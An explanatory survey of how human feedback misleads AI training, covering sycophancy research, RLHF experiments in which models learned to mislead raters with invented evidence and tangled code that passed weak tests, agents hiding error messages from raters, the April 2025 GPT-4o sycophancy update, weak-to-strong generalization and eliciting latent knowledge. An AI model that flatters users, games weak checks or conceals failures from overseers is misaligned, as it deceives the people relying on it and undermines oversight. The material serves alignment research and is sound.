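Suppose raters reject 10% of right answers (α) and approve 30% of wrong ones (β). If half of the answers are right, raters approve 60% of them overall. Raising accuracy to 70% would raise approval to 72%. Approval would also reach 72% if accuracy stayed at 50% but the wrong answers became convincing enough to raise β to 54%. It is impossible to tell these two changes apart from the ratings alone, and training rewards both equally.

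Researchers ran into this problem in 2017 when they trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of its attempts on video. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, where it seemed from the camera's angle to have a grip. Trial and error had led it to a position that people rewarded, which required no plan to deceive them. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. OpenAI concluded more generally that the method works only as well as people's sense of which behavior looks correct.

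### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to gain approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train chatbots. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

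Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though raters also favored truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But even a 56 to 44 split produces a reward gap of 0.24, and agreeing with someone usually takes less ability than finding out whether they are right.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgments. Across 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but they scored lower in 45% of the hardest cases. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by using another reward model to pick each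 endorsement from 4,096 attempts.

Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also usually preferred the corrections that came with explanations, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. They had not written the questions, so their errors probably came less from being flattered than from not knowing the answer or sharing the misconception.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers (best-of-N sampling) made an earlier model less likely to repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem, but Claude 2 became more likely to do so during its reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues offer a partial explanation. For each of many questions in which the user suggested something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward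 models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models from five families, taken from before and after each stage of training. They either put a wrong suggestion before a multiple-choice question or objected after the model had answered. Every base model (one trained only to continue text) already deferred to suggestions in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's.

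Every later version of the models gave up correct answers because the user objected, while base models did so much less often. In the Tülu 3 family, this was most common after the model had been trained to imitate example answers, and training on preferences then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it became more common at every stage. Yao and colleagues could not say which parts of the training caused these differences.

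They also show that the number of changed answers is a poor measure of deference. A model that gives the right option a probability of 90% and the suggested one 10% favors the right option by 2.2 in log-odds, while a model at 70% and 30% favors it by 0.8. A suggestion that shifts both models by 1.5 changes only the less confident model's answer. Training after the base stage made the right option's lead in log-odds about two to twenty times as large, so the later models often changed fewer answers without giving the suggestion in the question any less weight.

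Confidence in an answer did less to stop models from changing it in conversation. When the user replied with a wrong alternative, the later versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so the results do not show how often current chatbots, which can reason before they answer, give way to users.

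### Wrong answers that raters accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to detect. They used two benchmarks with reliable answers. In QuALITY, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters were experienced readers who had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own tests if they wished. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

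For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For APPS, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
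|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments, so nearly all of the extra approval came from a higher β. When the reward model was trained on judgments of arguments, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

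The models invented evidence before RLHF too, but afterwards their inventions were more convincing and their arguments for wrong answers more consistent. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters could easily find its error. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they were not being careless.

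Such errors are more dangerous than answers that the reward model overrates but people would not. A developer who reads a few examples will probably notice if the model has learned to write nonsense that scores well, but may miss answers that mislead people, because they can mislead the developer too.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup produced much of this effect. In the QuALITY experiments, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They re-ran only the setting with general preferences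 and did not repeat the human study.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that popular training software often truncates text, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulated raters who have no time to check long documents. The argument about the reward model is reasonable, because real raters often cannot check an answer's sources. The argument about truncation is weaker, because a developer would normally let a chatbot read the document it is answering questions about, and a model that cannot find the right answer can gain approval only by becoming more persuasive.

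The QuALITY results therefore show what can happen when accuracy is unattainable, but they probably overstate the effect in well-run training. The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not test whether fixing these issues would change the result.

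### When raters see only part of what happened

A chatbot that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work where raters can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes raters who see only a log and have to guess what happened. It assumes that raters prefer whichever log suggests the better outcome on average, given their beliefs. RLHF then favors the policy whose results look best to raters, which may not be the policy with the best results.

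Suppose an agent can try to install some software, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the value of a failure to −6 because the user discovers it later. If the agent doesn't try, the outcome is worth 0 and the log is blank, as it is after a hidden failure. A trusting rater who sees a blank log thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, and so values the outcome at −0.6.

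| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries and shows any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than a reference policy and also makes the rater overestimate it more than the reference policy does. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better to the rater unless the rater thinks a blank log has at least a five in six chance of concealing a failure.

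Too much suspicion by the rater causes a different problem. Suppose an installation always works but normally leaves no message, and the agent can print a long log that wastes the user's time. The true value of staying silent is 10, and the true value of printing the log is 8. But if the rater thinks silence is equally likely to mean the agent did nothing, the rater values silence at only 5, so the agent learns to print the log. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the rater's underestimation but performs worse than the reference policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

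They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF chooses a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, if each course of events always looks the same to the rater. Let J be a policy's true value, E⁺ the rater's average overestimation and E⁻ the average underestimation. Then

apparent value = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If a policy has a lower J than the best policy but a higher apparent value, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger than the best policy's. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

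A developer who knew what raters believed when they saw each log could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four tiny simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen badly, and the method found the best action in three, one of them by luck. Raters' beliefs are hard to know and differ from one rater to another. Even knowing them perfectly may not be enough. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer cannot learn from the ratings how much the user would mind the suppression.

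### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case of sycophancy in a public product involved ratings from users instead of paid raters. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

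OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the account does not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the ratings.

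The checks before release failed for a related reason. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction. The trial relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and treat behavior problems as grounds for delaying one.

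Users may be more biased than paid raters because they judge answers to their own questions. If a user believes something false, an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater, because they are the same person. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models therefore become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question rates the answer than when someone else does. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture, but they have not tested it.

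Another proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with two answers, the smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing wrong answers is exactly ln 4, which cancels the raters' preference. With that penalty, the model gives wrong answers 25% of the time, the same as before optimization. The penalty also requires software that can recognize agreement, which is often implicit in how an answer frames the question. If the software makes mistakes, optimization can exploit those too.

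### Rewards from tests and proofs

In programming and mathematics, developers can often replace the rater with an automatic check, such as running a program on test cases or verifying a proof. A persuasive explanation does not affect whether a program passes a test. An automatic check that rewards wrong answers is badly designed, but a reward model that does so may be accurately predicting its raters' preferences.

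The programming experiment of Wen and colleagues shows that what a model learns depends heavily on how its work is checked. The reward was automatic but used only two easy tests, although the benchmark had an average of 34 per problem, and the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, their models became more accurate, and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

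A proof checker is stricter, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. But it cannot check whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to take a job or how to word an apology, cannot be checked in either way.

### Ratings after the consequences

For some advice, raters can judge the result instead of the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. When the researchers trained the assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but customers made worse purchases. In one example, the assistant falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

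Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation, which adds a step before the rating. A language model simulates what the customer would buy and whether the product would meet their needs, and the rater judges the conversation with that information. The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, but it cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing a product falsely. They argue that even an imperfect simulation removes much of the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

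Two hundred people then used assistants trained in each way. True utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
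| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings could not have shown which was better. However, a language model simulated the raters used in training, and only the final comparison involved people. The task was also unusually easy to simulate, because a television either has the required resolution or it doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. The consequences of medical or career advice may take years to appear, and a simulation of them could contain the same misconceptions the rater has.

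Basing ratings on real outcomes would bring back the problem of selective labels. In the human study, people who bought something learned whether it met their requirements, but those who bought nothing received no new information. An assistant that talked a customer out of a good purchase might therefore never get a bad rating for it.

### AI critics

AI systems can also help raters while they judge, for instance by pointing out errors, writing test cases or arguing against the answer. This could reduce β without waiting for an outcome. But Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need it most. Training a critic on ratings of its criticisms would also reward it for sounding convincing, and replacing the rater with a weaker model would introduce that model's errors.

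Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters ask the model about what they could not see. If the model honestly described the hidden error message, the rater would correct the rating, but a human simulator would report that the installation had gone as the rater expected.

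## Strong models trained on weaker supervisors' labels

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer that raters would approve, it is hard to tell whether it lacked the right answer or had learned to give the one raters expect. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) made this measurable by replacing the human raters with a small language model whose mistakes they could count.

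They started with datasets whose correct answers they had, and split each in half. They trained a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on one half and used it to label the other. They then trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

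PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and that ceiling, so the PGR is 75%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0%. A PGR of 100% means only that the student reached the ceiling, which may still be far from perfect.

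### Language tasks, chess and chatbot preferences

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language benchmarks covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.

In chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best move, students recovered almost none of the performance gap with the smallest supervisors and sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without training on puzzles. Burns and colleagues got better results by working up through two intermediate models, each of which labeled puzzles for the next.

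The weakest results came from reward modeling, where the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. The "correct" labels were raters' preferences, so even the strong model trained on those labels learned to predict what raters preferred. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

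### How many mistakes the students copied

Students agreed with their supervisors on more examples than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some errors. A high PGR does not rule this out. Suppose a supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and the student matches 54 of those correct answers and corrects 21 of the 40 wrong ones. The student scores 75%, as in the example above, but repeats 19 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes.

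Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would have a PGR of zero. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

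The auxiliary confidence loss discourages copying by training the student partly on its own answers. Let s be the probability of "yes" according to the supervisor and f the probability according to the student. Let f̂ be the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1, and CE the log loss. The student minimizes

L = (1 − w) · CE(f, s) + w · CE(f, f̂)

which amounts to training it towards the target (1 − w)·s + w·f̂. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. With w = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, so the student keeps its answer. Burns and colleagues raised w gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels had the most influence at the start.

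This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and the students copied fewer mistakes. It made results slightly worse when the student was not much larger than the supervisor. The method sets the cut-off for rounding so that half the answers are "yes", which is appropriate only if the developer knows that the two answers are equally common. It also reinforces the student's confident mistakes along with its correct answers.

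### When copying is easy

Burns and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the kind of error as well as the number. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels, because it could not predict which ones were wrong. When they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers, it was only slightly more accurate than them.

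In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence stating whether the supervisor considered the answer correct. The average PGR fell to 0.2%, or to about 5% when the student was trained with the confidence loss. The student had the same abilities and labels as before, but predicting the supervisor's judgment had become easier than answering the question.

This supports one of the paper's caveats. A small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to imitate, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The chess models that predict human blunders are already an example. Using small models as supervisors may therefore make the problem look easier than it will be with human supervisors.

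The other caveat is that pretraining may already have included the answers, since people discuss many of the benchmark subjects online. Abilities that no human text demonstrates could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues examined this with image models trained on pictures without labels. An older classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a student that reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. So the effect doesn't require earlier exposure to the answers, but the experiment still used a task that people can do.

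### Theories of which errors carry over

Theorists have since tried to explain why a student trained to match its supervisor ends up better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes an influential result from 2024:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the disagreement between the student and the labels after training, and ε is a residual term. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 5, the misfit is 2 and ε is zero, the student's error is at most 3. A student that fits every label has no misfit and so no guaranteed improvement. But misfit helps only if the labels the student fails to fit are the mistaken ones. Proofs often ensure this by assuming that the true function is one the student can learn.

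Li and Cai (2026) drop that assumption in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. For a student with a linear learning rule, they split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it filters out. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from.

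Unlabeled data can't show which situation applies. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds that differ only in the correct answers. The supervisors give the same answers and the students learn the same functions in both, but training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. A limited number of correct labels can show which situation applies, and the number needed to choose among supervisors does not grow with the size of the student's representation. These proofs don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, because that is not linear.

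Other papers disagree about which feature of training matters most. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student has more capacity, its training penalizes complexity more heavily, or training stops before it absorbs the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels, and finds that the supervisor's own accuracy and calibration limit the student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and data that share a systematic bias, such as one tied to demographic groups, and derives conditions under which the student fails to improve. A shared bias of this kind is closer to the emergency doctors' situation than a small model's miscellaneous errors are.

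### A search that recovered almost the whole gap

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The student had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor half a billion, and the main task was predicting chat preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

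One of their methods, which had a PGR of 78%, estimates how often the supervisor misses a true case and how often it raises a false alarm, the α and β of the hypothetical hospital. Both rates can vary from example to example. The method uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the untrained student's own prediction, so a label counts for less where the supervisor seems unreliable. It then trains the student on the combined labels and repeats the estimate.

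The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR for each submission. They never saw the correct labels, but the scores were computed from those labels, so the labels still guided the search. A developer whose task has no known answers could not run such a search. The agents also found shortcuts that did not use the supervisor, such as marking the most frequent answer to a math problem as correct.

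The best method also worked on math and programming, while another method the researchers tested worked on math but failed on programming. When they tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to extract the larger model's preferences. *Trust Functions* (2026), which also tries to learn when to trust a weak label, notes that confident wrong labels do the most damage when the new data differ from the training data.

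### Labels chosen for mutual consistency

A more radical option is to discard the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label the data itself, using an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = a · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

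where a is a weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. On its own, it would also reward giving every example the same label. The penalty for contradictions prevents this, for instance by not allowing two different answers to a math problem both to be correct.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label the model predicts from the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck on early mistakes. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

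| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with human or correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Telling true answers from misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd labels) |

Before training, the model in the TruthfulQA test was right only about 60% of the time. It had evidently learned more about which claims are misconceptions than its answers showed.

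The comparison with crowd labels is less conclusive than it looks, because each training example in Alpaca had one person's label, while the test used the majority vote of four people. ICM may have won by avoiding individual raters' noise, just as the models of individual bail judges avoided the judges' noise. The test also could not detect errors that most raters share. A better test was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man. People were right 60% of the time, and the model reached 80% whether it was trained with ICM or on correct labels.

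Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one using a reward model trained on ICM labels and the other using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and programming, where the human labels were probably more accurate. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't show which assistant was more often correct.

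ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. That failure is harmless, since consistency cannot reveal an arbitrary preference. It would be worse if the labels consistently followed the wrong concept, such as what most people believe. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the success of such methods by treating the pretrained model as a prior that favors some labelings over others. That prior comes largely from human text, so ICM avoids the errors of particular raters but not necessarily those of the people who wrote the text.

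Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a method similar to ICM that takes less compute, and several methods that examine a model's internal activity. They also tested training on easy questions in the hope that the model would do well on hard ones. Given a collection of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were correct, or when some questions had no factual answer. No method was reliable on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The models had 8 or 70 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might do better.

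### Judging research proposals

All these experiments had an answer key, even if it sometimes recorded only what most raters preferred. Some judgments can't be checked until much later, if ever. For example, whether a research project would make future AI systems safer may depend on what those systems turn out to be like. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore scores models by how often they agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better.

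Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, four researchers to each proposal. They gave scores from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised the scores. Before discussion, researchers who had not worked together agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% among judgments made with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart, and it treats that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time.

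The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, 60% is about two standard errors above chance, and the result is less certain than that suggests because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had made much effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web.

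A high score would show that a model could replace some of the feedback researchers now give one another, as Baig and colleagues intend, but not that the preferred projects are better. If the researchers all overrate a fashionable technique, a model scores higher by sharing their mistake than by judging the technique correctly. Some models given examples of earlier ratings tried to predict the raters by checking which techniques particular researchers liked.

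The recorded discussions suggest that some of the disagreement concerned facts. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which later experiments could sometimes test. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, where there may be no single right answer. Keeping only confident, clear-cut preferences removes much of this disagreement, along with the cases in which a second opinion would be most useful.

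Carrying out some of the projects would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. But if researchers carried out only the proposals they liked, they would have no results for the rejected ones, just as doctors have no results for patients they never tested.

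## Getting a model to report what it knows

Carrying out a research project eventually reveals something about its value. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) deals with questions that offer no such check, because the model already understands the situation better than anyone who could label its answers. This reverses the hospital case, where the emergency doctors knew things the model didn't, such as what the ECG showed. If a model in the ELK setting learns to answer as people would, they never benefit from what it knows.

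The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, made the problem well known. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge how good the predicted videos look, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos that model rates highly.

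Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the videos would look equally good. More cameras make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor, and the owner would be in an arms race with the vault's security system.

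The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, because otherwise it couldn't predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has left with it. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully when they can't tell.

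### Two reporters with the same training score

At least two kinds of reporter would answer the simple cases perfectly. A direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's representation of the world. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

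| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only cases like those in the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answer. The training data therefore give no reason to prefer the translator, and labeling errors favor the simulator. If people label 10,000 simple cases and make the same predictable mistake in 1% of them, a perfect translator's answers will differ from 100 of the labels, while a perfect simulator's will match them all. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, because the problem remains even if the labels are flawless.

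Their method is a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a bad reporter. To keep the situations simple, they usually assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. The two nets can contain very different variables.

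### Better-informed labelers

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since the operator knows more than the camera shows. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three different ones, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

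The breaker responds with an improved simulator, which uses the human's picture of the world but does its own best inference within it instead of copying the observer's mediocre reasoning. It therefore checks all hundred weaknesses and catches number 9. It misses only tampering that the predictor itself fails to recognize, which the translator also misses, so their scores are equal again. But if the vault's AI exploits something missing from the human picture altogether, such as an undiscovered physical effect in transistors, the translator reports the tampering and the improved simulator doesn't.

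The builder can then let AI assistants teach people about transistors and everything else the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. Even so, training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than explaining it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might be much easier to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that adds little to the resources needed to train the original system, since developers might otherwise skip it. Within that limit, people might never learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the limit allows would then still fit all their labels.

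### Penalties on the simulator

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, the builder can try penalizing complexity. This might favor the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose that simulating a person takes a billion parameters with any predictor. Translation might take 100 million parameters if the predictor represents solid objects, but 10 billion if it represents the world as atoms or fields and "diamond" has to be built up from them. In the second case, the penalty favors the simulator because it needs fewer parameters.

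A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator must work through a human's beliefs to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But if the training questions are easy to answer from the human's beliefs, the simulator's computing time stays fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the others, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. They leave this as an open direction.

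The builder can also penalize a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The theft happens before the final video, so the translator should be able to answer early, whereas the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed what the video will show. This fails if a robber first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The simulator can then answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, because people will believe the diamond is safe either way, while the translator has to wait longer for the predictor to compute whether it really is safe.

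### The prize proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas for getting a model to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC gave the 32 main prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had already published, then described a new counterexample to each group of these proposals.

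Several entrants proposed rewarding varied answers, because when two situations produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, the translator gives different answers and the simulator gives the same one. However, a simulator can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. If a person watching the video would put the chance of tampering at 5%, this simulator reports tampering in about 5% of such cases, whether or not any has occurred.

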